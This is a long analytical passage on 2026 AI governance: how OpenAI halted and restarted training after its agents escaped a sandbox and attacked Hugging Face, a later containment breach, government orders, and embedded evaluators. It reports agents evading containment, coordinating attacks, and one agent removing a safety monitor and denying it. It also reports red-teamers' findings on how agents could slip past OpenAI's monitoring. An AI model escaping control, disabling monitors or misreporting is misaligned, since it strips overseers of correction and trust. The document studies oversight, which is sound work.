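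At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to release a model, and the foundation's safety committee can block the release. OpenAI uses a different procedure to take down a model that is already public.

Anthropic's published controls, such as the approvals its risk reports need, mostly govern whether work may go ahead. They are better suited to decisions about an upcoming model than to stopping a running job that has gone wrong. At Google DeepMind, management makes these decisions.

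In all three companies, the developer itself also decides when to resume, unless a government has ordered the halt.

### The pause OpenAI announced on 18 August

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing models, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July and moved to shut the agents down, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

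What the company announced a month later as a two-week pause was really several stoppages of different lengths:

- Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet.
- It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and the run was still on hold on 18 August.
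- Many jobs involving Astra, its next model, also remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

OpenAI slowed down for the same two reasons that it rewrote its framework, the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. The timing suggests that the attack was the main reason the pause began, since Kahn puts its start in late July and OpenAI reached its preliminary conclusion about Astra on 7 August. That conclusion better explains why so much stayed on hold afterwards.

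OpenAI doesn't say which person or committee ordered the pause. Its framework leaves such decisions to the company's leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, so the leadership presumably ordered it. Altman publicly defended the pause, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports.

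To resume work, OpenAI first restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed each remaining job to decide whether it could safely restart. It required stronger isolation for jobs that run code written by a model and redesigned its networks so that breaking into one job would not be enough to reach the internet. Safety and alignment research moved to the new systems first. For the largest run, OpenAI wanted more evidence of aligned behavior from smaller runs, but it didn't specify how much would be enough or give any outsider a say.

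The restart also relied on monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research, some from Anthropic, showing that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect what a model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

Anthropic reached a different conclusion that month, saying its own models would need no pause if everyone followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios. The two companies may both have been right, since their models and test systems differ, but each was judging its own models.

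### The pause from 20 September to 1 October

OpenAI's new controls failed 33 days after the company announced them. On Sunday 20 September, a research model running in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access was trying to identify the author of a blog post. The model found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to query a public chatbot.

*What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) uses OpenAI's incident report to describe what happened next. After an initial test, the model sent 18 more questions, most of them containing clues about the author. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member picked it up about three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have ended the run, but it failed. Staff were confused about whether they should stop the run, and someone did so by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

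That is five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule allows for clearing a serious alert. The model did little damage, and most of the chatbot's answers didn't help it. But OpenAI had written in August that it was working toward automatic shutdown for severe problems and clearer rules on who could stop a run or approve a restart, and a month later neither was working reliably.

The incident also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's safety case, which assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was false, and the second was only partly true, since a review of the logs found other requests whose seriousness the monitor had underrated. In some of them, the model had reached a service that no longer worked, and the monitor wrongly classified these attempts as failures because the replies were useless. A separate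 detector might have detected the unusual traffic, but OpenAI had configured it to ignore that environment.

The halt covered training, evaluation and any tool use by OpenAI's most capable models. Sources differ on when it began. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, places the decision on Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents involving federal websites. But Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for self-improving AI, wrote that running the models "remains stopped", which implies an earlier start, and OpenAI later dated the pause from 20 September. The public therefore probably learned of the halt five days after it began.

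Before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, which means testing the safeguards by trying to defeat them. It added two independent layers of blocking to the network route and began testing whether its alerts worked. It also abandoned the model involved and planned a new run. The training process had already penalized the escape correctly, so OpenAI could not fix the problem just by correcting the reward.

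The pause ended after 11 days. By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access and continually testing the containment with its strongest models. The training job now stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report.

### What the 35-second limit covers

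OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central stopping system that the company introduced on 9 November. It halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

1. The monitoring system sends the identity of the suspect job to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
2. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission.
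3. Finding that it doesn't, the software refuses the request.

The delay happens because the software stores permissions for a short time, so a job can briefly keep using an old one. OpenAI hopes to make the stop immediate. The method cuts off the model's output, but a program the model has already started might keep running unless something else stops it.

The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to halt, and in September nearly all the delay came before that decision. If the staff had used their full 30 minutes and Control Room had then worked as designed, the run would have ended about 46 minutes after the escape began, instead of roughly 2 hours and 45 minutes. An automatic stop at the first alert would have ended it after little more than 15 minutes. So the new system is a large improvement only if the monitor can trigger it directly, or if staff know they are allowed to.

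Control Room is also built to fail safely. If it breaks down, or somebody disables or tampers with it, the software refuses every request from the jobs it covers until it is working again. An intruder who disabled it would therefore stop OpenAI's frontier research rather than free a model. The same design makes ordinary outages disruptive, and engineers who face repeated ones may ask for a way around the system. The power to approve such a bypass would then matter as much as the power to halt.

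凤凰网 reports that the system covers all research jobs on frontier models and that OpenAI is extending it to other research.

### Who should approve a restart

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, sees containment failures as engineering problems. He told the journalist Ezra Klein, in an interview that Zinner discusses, that a company should find the cause, fix it and improve its process. Huang said that Nvidia devotes 80% of its effort to verification and that AI labs do roughly the reverse. He wants them to spend far more on testing and welcomes outside auditors. In this account, the company would still decide when its systems were safe enough to run again. Klein thinks companies should have to show that AI capable of improving itself is safe before they pursue it.

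There is a decent case for leaving the decision to the developer, whose engineers understand the systems best. An outside reviewer might need weeks to learn what they already know. OpenAI has also shown it will accept delay. It calls the cost of the August changes "great", and it kept its largest run on hold when it could have resumed everything at once.

The September incident weakens that case. OpenAI had judged by August that its improved environments were safe enough for some frontier work, and one of them leaked within five weeks. An outsider might also have missed the network gap, but one who insisted on seeing the automatic shutdown work before training resumed would have had a good chance of finding that it didn't. Such a drill requires little knowledge of AI, and a company could run it every month.

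In a September policy statement, OpenAI called for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

### The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Governments can also halt a model, as the United States in effect did in June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, Anthropic had to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, inside or outside the United States.

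Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned the models off for all customers to make sure it complied with the letter. The letter didn't require Anthropic to withdraw them from Americans, but presumably the company couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises companies to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (2026) had reported the shutdown by 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the letter arrived.

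The Commerce Department relied on export control laws, which restrict transfers of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic, the letter cited "national security authorities", and the government was concerned about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, but the government had not released it when Just Security published *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check whether the order had an expiry date or what appeal it allowed.

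Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. The department had moved from controlling the transfer of a technology to controlling who may use it, and foreigners would now need US approval to use the two models. The order was also poorly suited to the danger because it applied only to foreigners, and if users could bypass the safeguards, Americans could too. If Anthropic obeyed it literally, foreign safety researchers on its staff would lose access to the models whose safeguards needed fixing.

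In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed in principle that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. The Commerce Department sent its letter without such a public process. The European Commission's power to restrict or recall a model is closer to what Anthropic described, because the AI Act sets out in advance when the Commission may use it.

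### A request from the National Security Agency

Officials can also ask for a halt without ordering one. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses their models had found. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) summarizes the story.

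The two companies replied publicly on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They announced no pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that both companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for disclosing such findings carefully but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Her objection to slowing the research is stronger here than for a runaway training job, because stopping the job removes the danger, while a weakness in a code is still there when researchers stop looking for it.

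A request leaves the final decision to the company, which can accept part of it and publish its reasons, as these two did. But a company may find it hard to refuse an agency whose government can cancel its contracts. Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February and spent much of the year in court over what followed. The NSA also has mixed interests, because a weakness that endangers American data might help it read someone else's. That is a reason for another official to review such requests, even when they aren't binding.

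### The cases side by side

| Case | Who declares it | Who acts | Scope | Time limit | Who ends it | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model, reported in July | OpenAI | OpenAI | Staff access to one model | None announced | OpenAI | Its own account |
| OpenAI's first pause, from July | OpenAI | OpenAI | Risky research jobs, some reinforcement learning and the largest planned run | None announced; one part lasted two weeks | OpenAI, job by job | Its own technical report and a Senate investigation |
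| OpenAI's second pause, September | OpenAI | OpenAI staff, who stopped the first run by hand | Training, testing and tool use by the most capable models | None; it lasted 11 days | OpenAI | Its own incident report |
| Commerce Department order, June | The commerce secretary | Anthropic | Foreigners' access to two models; in practice, everyone's | Not public | The department, by approving access | Not public |
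| NSA request, December | The NSA | The companies, which announced no pause | Cryptography research | None reported | The companies | None reported |

OpenAI did not need outside approval to end any of its halts. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) mentions a Senate investigation, but that investigation concerns the Hugging Face attack and began afterward. OpenAI has published a good deal about both pauses, far more than the Commerce Department has about its order, but it chose what to include.

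### Halts that come too late

OpenAI first paused after an attack on Hugging Face, but there had been earlier warnings. In June, one of OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on an Australian government website that holds Medicare statistics. TechSpot reports that the Australian authorities did not hear about it until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. If the company had detected that incident and treated it as a reason to stop, its agents might not have reached Hugging Face.

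A halt can also come late because it depends on a formal finding. OpenAI's framework told it to halt development at the Critical level, but a model reached that level only when the company said it had. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) appeared on 25 July, five days after OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September. Astra was not the model that carried out the attack, so the experts and the company were partly judging different things. To its credit, OpenAI stopped a lot of work before making any finding.

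An escape from a sandbox is a better trigger for a halt than a capability level, because people can usually agree on whether it happened. A rule could require a halt after any confirmed escape, however harmless it looked, and leave the argument about capabilities for later. Such a rule would have stopped the September run promptly. It would also cause some needless halts, and Condon reports that OpenAI expects to have to pause again anyway.

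Even a halt triggered by an escape depends on somebody noticing the escape. Transluce, a research firm that evaluates AI, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Kahn reports that OpenAI had not responded to questions about this. If Transluce is right, OpenAI may have halted for the less serious of two incidents that weekend.

### Emergencies as a route to control

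The opposite danger is that someone uses an emergency to gain power or to avoid a safety rule. The clearest examples so far come from government. In February, the defense secretary threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its usual restrictions. In its June order, a letter that the public could not read, the Commerce Department claimed a new power over who may use a model. There is no good evidence that the order was meant to punish Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon, and the reported weakness in the safeguards may have been serious. But the order set a precedent that a later commerce secretary could use for a worse reason.

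An expiry date would limit that risk. The department could have acted on its own authority for a few weeks, after which the restriction would lapse unless a court or another independent body approved it on published grounds. A halt to a dangerous training run needs a review date instead of an expiry date.

A developer's most likely excuse for skipping a safety step may be defense. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If a rival's agents or the developer's own escaped agents were attacking the company, executives could argue, perhaps correctly, that they had to run their strongest model immediately, without the usual tests. Zinner reports that OpenAI used models to help test its safeguards during the September pause, so halts already seem to need exceptions. A developer could list the permitted exceptions in advance, keep monitoring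 on while it uses them, and have them expire within days.

Governments could also push for an early restart. When reporters asked President Trump in September about slowing AI, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China. A government that saw falling behind as the greater emergency might press a company to resume before its engineers were satisfied. None of OpenAI's published conditions for restarting would prevent that.

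OpenAI also appears to have no rule against permanently changing its safeguards during a halt. It announced the rewrite of its framework on 18 August, while its largest run was on hold and the old framework still applied. As far as anyone can tell, the changes made the rules stricter, and waiting until the halt ended would have delayed useful protections. A complete ban on amendments during an emergency would therefore go too far. It would be enough to let a company tighten its rules during a halt, but require it to wait until the halt ends and follow the ordinary procedure before loosening them.

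## What audits and evaluators working inside companies have found

Outsiders could hardly have warned OpenAI about the weaknesses that led to its second pause, because most of what they know about a developer's controls comes from the developer. Inspectors who can see a company's records and talk to its staff are better able to find such weaknesses. In 2026, a few of them worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic and found problems that nobody could have found by reading the companies' safety frameworks.

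### Four kinds of inspection

An internal audit team belongs to the company but reports to the board, not to the executives whose work it examines. An outside reviewer judges whether the evidence supports a document the company has written, such as a report on a model's risks. A full external audit compares the company's practices with a standard somebody else wrote. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, with some freedom to choose what to examine.

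| Inspection | Who appoints the inspectors | Who pays | What they see | Who may publish | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The board, usually through its audit committee | The company | In principle, everything | Normally nobody; the board gets the report | Management, to the board |
| Outside review of a risk report | The company, at Anthropic with the trust's approval | Donors or the company | The report, often unredacted, and answers to questions | The reviewer, after any redactions | Nobody, unless the company has promised to |
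| Full external audit | The company, or whoever a law names | Usually the company | Whatever the contract or law opens up | Depends on the contract or law | Management, if the contract or law requires it |
| Embedded evaluator | The company | Donors or the company | Much of what staff see, or an agreed part of it | The evaluator, after any redactions | Nobody, unless the company has promised to |

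An outside reviewer or embedded evaluator can therefore find a serious flaw that no one has a duty to fix. Internal auditors are better placed to get flaws fixed, but the public doesn't hear from them.

Nobody seems to have published a full external audit of a frontier developer's safety practices. METR, which has done most of the outside assessments so far, doesn't call itself an auditor. One obstacle to a full audit is that AI safety has no industry-accepted equivalent of the accounting rules that firms use to audit a company's books. The compulsory audits proposed in Congress would need such a standard too.

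### The case for internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) starts from a model, common among listed companies, that divides risk management among three groups. At an AI developer, the teams that train and release models would be responsible for the risks. Safety and security staff would advise and challenge those teams. Internal auditors would do neither job and would tell the board whether both groups were doing what they claimed.

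An audit team that answered to the board would give directors a second source of information. In 2024, Caputo worried that OpenAI's board relied on a safety group whose members the chief executive appointed. The audit team could check what that group was passing on to the board. Schuett adds that the team could be a contact point for whistleblowers.

He acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it is only as good as the people who do it. He cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but these are weak evidence that audit causes the improvement, since well-run companies are probably more willing to pay for good auditors. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored suggest that few AI developers have visibly tried internal audit.

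*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers whether a company should use only its own staff for internal audit, hire an outside firm for everything, or combine the two. Outsiders are more independent, but each one who sees sensitive technical information adds a security risk. The paper favors a mixed team, with a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists and decides how much each of them needs to see. Auditors could read the most sensitive material in a secure room, or have access that expires after a set time.

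The next choice is how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, a company audited once a year would release about three models between audits. More frequent audits would keep up better but would take more time from the safety staff whose work they are meant to improve. They suggest auditing different subjects at different frequencies, with the fastest-changing controls audited most often.

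### Three weeks inside OpenAI's monitoring

The most detailed published inspection of a developer's controls began on 21 July 2026, the day after OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. An AI model in that system reviews the agents' actions and flags signs of misalignment, meaning behavior that goes against the developer's intentions, for people to look at.

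The two researchers could read OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and the instructions given to the monitor. They also interviewed about a dozen staff. They had an escort and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They mainly asked how much of the agents' activity the monitor covered and whether an agent could disable or subvert the monitor.

On coverage, Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, reports these findings:

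- Between 75% and 94% of the agent activity from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring.
- For the company's internal coding agents, the figure was 99.2%.
- The monitor missed some of the eligible activity. From May to July, one gap left out about 10% of what the coding agents did.
- When the inspection began, the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning runs at all.

If the monitor missed a tenth of the eligible activity, it was reading at most about 89% of what the coding agents did. A director who saw only the 99.2% figure would have been reassured, and an outsider would have been unlikely to discover the gap without seeing how the system worked.

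Coverage of 89% would give an 89% chance of catching misconduct only if misconduct were spread evenly across everything the agents did, and an agent trying to avoid the monitor would act where it wasn't being monitored. The researchers found that agents could have kept hundreds of their recent actions from being checked. They also found that coding agents could, in principle, get around their restrictions and do anything the person running them could do. For at least one of the gaps, the researchers couldn't check whether any agent had exploited it. Constantin mentions a separate report that a GPT-6 Astra agent at OpenAI removed a safety monitor and then denied it, which suggests that these weaknesses matter in practice.

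OpenAI's staff had noticed one of the coverage gaps before the inspection and fixed it while the researchers were there. The company has since said that it patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, though METR said in the same announcement that it had not evaluated this (Reuters, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, 2026). In August, OpenAI began requiring monitoring of reinforcement learning on its strongest models. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The inspection may have contributed to that change, but the attack on Hugging Face had already given OpenAI a strong reason to make it.

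The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a much shorter account on 22 October, about ten weeks after they finished. OpenAI removed the details of the most serious flaw. This was sensible, because a description of how to escape a monitor could help an agent do it, but without the details readers cannot judge how hard the flaw was to exploit.

The inspection also covered only the system as it stood on 21 July, and it focused on what the monitor could detect. Even a perfect monitor would not have ended the September escape sooner, because the delay came after the alert.

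OpenAI had already let outsiders investigate the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent on OpenAI's premises, studying how the agents had used an unauthorized message board to coordinate the attack. The visit was planned for two days, but the data was too limited, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. METR reported that, except where its account said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is a good sign of cooperation, though a team that has to return for more data depends on the company's permission.

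Anthropic had gone through a similar exercise in the spring. METR (2026) describes a three-week test in which one of its staff looked for weaknesses in some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the tester was told to imagine being an evil Claude that wanted to run itself secretly inside the company. The test found several new flaws, some of which Anthropic patched. METR judged that none of the flaws severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage.

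The tester at Anthropic examined only part of its systems, and the comparison with a published risk report set a different bar from the one at OpenAI, so the two tests do not show that Anthropic's monitoring was better. The 26-page report on Anthropic is also private. Even at METR, only some staff received a copy, and it was redacted.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A risk report is a developer's argument that its models are safe enough to keep using. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, which provide some record of how a company and its reviewer deal with each other.

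In the first report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public. But they had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of their questions in good faith, and they thought their methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. They expected checking such answers to become more important.

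In March 2026, METR again read an unredacted report, this time on Opus 4.6, and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope (METR, 2026). This is useful because readers of the redacted version can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or something embarrassing, but a reviewer who has seen the full text can at least say whether the company's choices were reasonable.

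The next review covered Anthropic's February assessment of the risks from AI automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw five passages Anthropic had withheld from the public and a draft of its internal review, and they received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. METR anticipated changes to Anthropic's report in the updated version and promised a further update if the final text contained anything that materially affected its opinion.

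Anthropic expected to change its report while an outsider was reviewing it, which suggests that the review had some effect. In this kind of exchange, a reviewer might soften a criticism in return for a correction. Publishing both versions is a good protection against this, since anyone can compare them and see which criticisms disappeared.

The reviews are slow, though. METR published this one on 8 May, and its review of the same subject in Anthropic's August report on 5 November. Each came about three months after the report it covered, which is nearly the interval between major models. Unless a board delayed approving a release until the review came out, it would get the criticism when it was already thinking about the next model.

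### Evaluators with employee-like access

Most outside testing used to take place on the finished model, just before release. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Some risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. And a model may behave better when it recognizes that someone is testing it.

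In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

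Anthropic began about a month later. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that a team from METR had started to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was talking to several other organizations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people from METR have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information but can't veto their conclusions.

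METR's first findings were about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is hard to judge from outside and bears directly on the danger of runaway self-improvement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers.

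That explanation is plausible, and in a sense it is a safety argument, because helping rivals go faster would add to the risk METR was studying. But the redactions leave the public to take METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which is better only to the extent that people trust METR. Trust matters more than usual here because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together, so another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

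METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether the findings depended on that material. It used this right to publish a table of important evidence, showing what it could and couldn't discuss. If METR had lacked this right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organizations, each with a separate task:

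- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including behavior that the company's own tests may have missed. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitoring system.
- Transluce is spending six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
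- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

Each organization gets the access that OpenAI agrees its task requires, which may include unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with staff. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge, but thinks it may well satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. He also credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners and valuable subjects.

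An evaluator with an employee's access is more likely to come across problems it wasn't looking for than a team that can see only the files for its own assignment, though METR can set its own priorities for the training run it is studying. The narrow start may have been reasonable caution if OpenAI widens access after the pilot, but if it keeps the same limits, it will have replaced Altman's promise with a weaker one.

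The four assignments also differ in how independent they are. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but an evaluator that the company might buy is still less independent than an auditor.

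Apollo Research's publication terms with OpenAI are more detailed than most. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's freedom to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

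Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from having one engineer's mistake reported as fact. But an evaluator who asks the company to confirm a statement has to reveal it, and in a small team that might be enough to identify who made it.

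### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Staff had a recent reason to worry about that, because on 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes both sides of the dispute.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

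The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the way it was done. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job requires talking to an outside evaluator might still go beyond what a policy allows. A company with valuable secrets needs rules about who may share them, and it can't excuse every breach just because the recipient works on safety. But a vague rule gives managers a lot of discretion over whom to punish. Outsiders would need to see the policy, the messages and the researchers' instructions to decide who was right.

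The dispute could make evaluators less effective regardless of who was right. The two researchers who studied OpenAI's monitoring relied partly on interviews with about a dozen staff. Staff who fear for their jobs may answer an evaluator's questions without mentioning problems the evaluator didn't know to ask about. Nobody can measure how much is withheld this way, because the evaluator never learns what was left out.

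The special protection for safety staff in California's SB 53 covers reports to officials and superiors, but not to outside evaluators. A developer could fill this gap by stating in writing what staff may tell embedded evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those terms. It could also let evaluators interview staff without a manager present and without telling the company who said what.

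### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't a check at all, because it has too few staff, it is too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He particularly objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, because a bank supervisor works for a government that can punish the bank, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

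He is right about the powers. Anthropic could end the arrangement, and no law would stop it. But ending it would be public and, after such a prominent promise, embarrassing. METR can also give information to people who do have power, such as Anthropic's trust, which can replace most of the board. In November Amodei asked for a law requiring embedded evaluators, which would answer much of the objection if Congress agreed. Until then, a developer could make its promise firmer by signing fixed-term contracts and notifying its trust or a state official before ending one early.

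Gyges's point about METR's closeness to AI companies is harder to answer. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. He compares this with accounting, where such ties could disqualify an auditor. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but disclosure doesn't remove people's reluctance to criticize their friends.

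METR is under less financial pressure than a firm that relies on fees. It is a nonprofit, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, so losing access to one company would probably not ruin it. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own its stock or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator would be a stronger remedy. A randomized trial of environmental auditors in India suggests that changing who selects and pays an auditor can change what the auditor reports.

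METR's findings are also evidence about its independence. It publicly reported serious flaws in OpenAI's monitoring and said that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. An evaluator under the companies' influence would have been less likely to do either. But these reports don't include the most important test, in which an evaluator says publicly that a developer should stop doing something profitable.

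### Secrecy and the shortage of evaluators

Companies have reason to be careful about which evaluators they let in, because attackers who can't break into a developer might try its evaluator instead. In March 2026 someone stole a key that METR used to run public AI models, and in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

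The precautions at OpenAI address this risk fairly well. If evaluators use the company's machines on its premises, a break-in at their own office exposes much less. But they can't easily use their own tools or show a puzzling result to a colleague, and every test leaves a record that the company could read.

Secrecy about results needs a different solution. A developer could give the full findings to someone other than competitors or the general public. Anthropic's trustees would be obvious candidates, but a regulator with secure facilities would be better because it could act on the findings. The public version could then omit trade secrets while someone outside the company still had the full results.

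Expertise may be the scarcest resource. METR has taken part in almost every inspection so far, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If its researchers share a blind spot, a second review by METR won't reveal it. The wider group of evaluators that the two companies have now brought in should help. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's program that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second team can repeat a test, people don't have to rely on the first team's reputation.

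### Checking the governance around the model

Some inspections don't need rare technical skills. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model from audits of the systems around it and of the people who make decisions about it.

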